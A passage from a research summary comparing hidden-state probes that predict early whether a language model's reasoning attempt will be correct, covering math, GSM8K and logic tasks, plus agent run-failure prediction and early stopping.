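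Wrong attempts are therefore usually shorter here, the reverse of the pattern on competition mathematics, so a baseline that ranks shorter attempts higher would do badly. The 448-token limit may exaggerate the effect. About 36% of attempts reached it, and the test excludes any that never stated an answer, so many long wrong attempts could be missing.

The result did not clearly carry over to other settings. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the early hidden states added 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) to a baseline with problem features, and the probe was right in 53% of 253 within-question pairs (45% to 61%). Timing barely separated correct from wrong attempts on these problems. With the second version of the model on the logic task, the probe was right in 57% of 102 pairs (46% to 67%). All three intervals include both no effect and a useful one.

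### Why the two studies differ

| | Bulut's reconstruction | Kirin's second set |
|---|---|---|
| Model | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Ouro-RLTT, 2.6 billion parameters |
| Task | Competition mathematics | Artificial logic questions with three options |
| Token limit | About 32,000 | 448 |
| Attempts per question | 256 | 4 |
| Hidden states | Last layer, latest four tokens | Three layers on four loops, averaged over the prompt and first 48 tokens |
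| Within-question result | 0.496 at 4 tokens, 0.525 at 32 | 0.740 at 48 tokens |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Kirin's interval starts at 0.636, while Bulut's intervals for the main probe stay at or below 0.60 at every cut.

How far the reasoning has progressed probably matters. Forty-eight tokens are more than a tenth of the longest trace possible in Kirin's test, and by then the model may have chosen its approach. At that point in a mathematics trace of several thousand tokens, the model may still be restating the problem. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bulut's main probe was also at chance after 512 tokens.

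Kirin's probe also uses more information. It averages over every token so far and combines several layers, while Bulut's uses only the latest four tokens at one layer. A sign of haste near the beginning could remain in the average after it has faded from the latest hidden states. Running Kirin's type of probe on the 256-attempt data would show how much of the difference comes from the probe rather than the task.

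The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. On two of the three problems where Bulut found a strong early signal, the model sometimes answered too soon, which Kirin's probe also seems to detect. Answering too soon may be common on short logic questions and rare on competition mathematics, where failures more often come from long attempts that go wrong later. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states of correct and wrong solutions on GSM8K moved in similar ways during the early steps and diverged later.

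### The same check on agents

Pooled scores can also mislead for AI agents, which work through a task by using tools over many turns. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applied Bulut's kind of check to repeated runs of the same tasks. On 80,036 coding runs, predicting whether a run would fail from the failure rate of the same task's other runs gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945, although a score that depends only on the task is at chance when comparing runs of the same task.

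Early predictors that used the current run, including hidden-state probes, generally had within-task AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. On the same coding runs, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour improved from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after 20. On a separate set of 67,074 runs, it stayed at about 0.50. The later figures cover only runs that lasted that long, so part of the improvement may come from which runs remain.

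Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then simulated stopping unpromising runs after five turns and using the saved tokens for other attempts. This solved more tasks only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.
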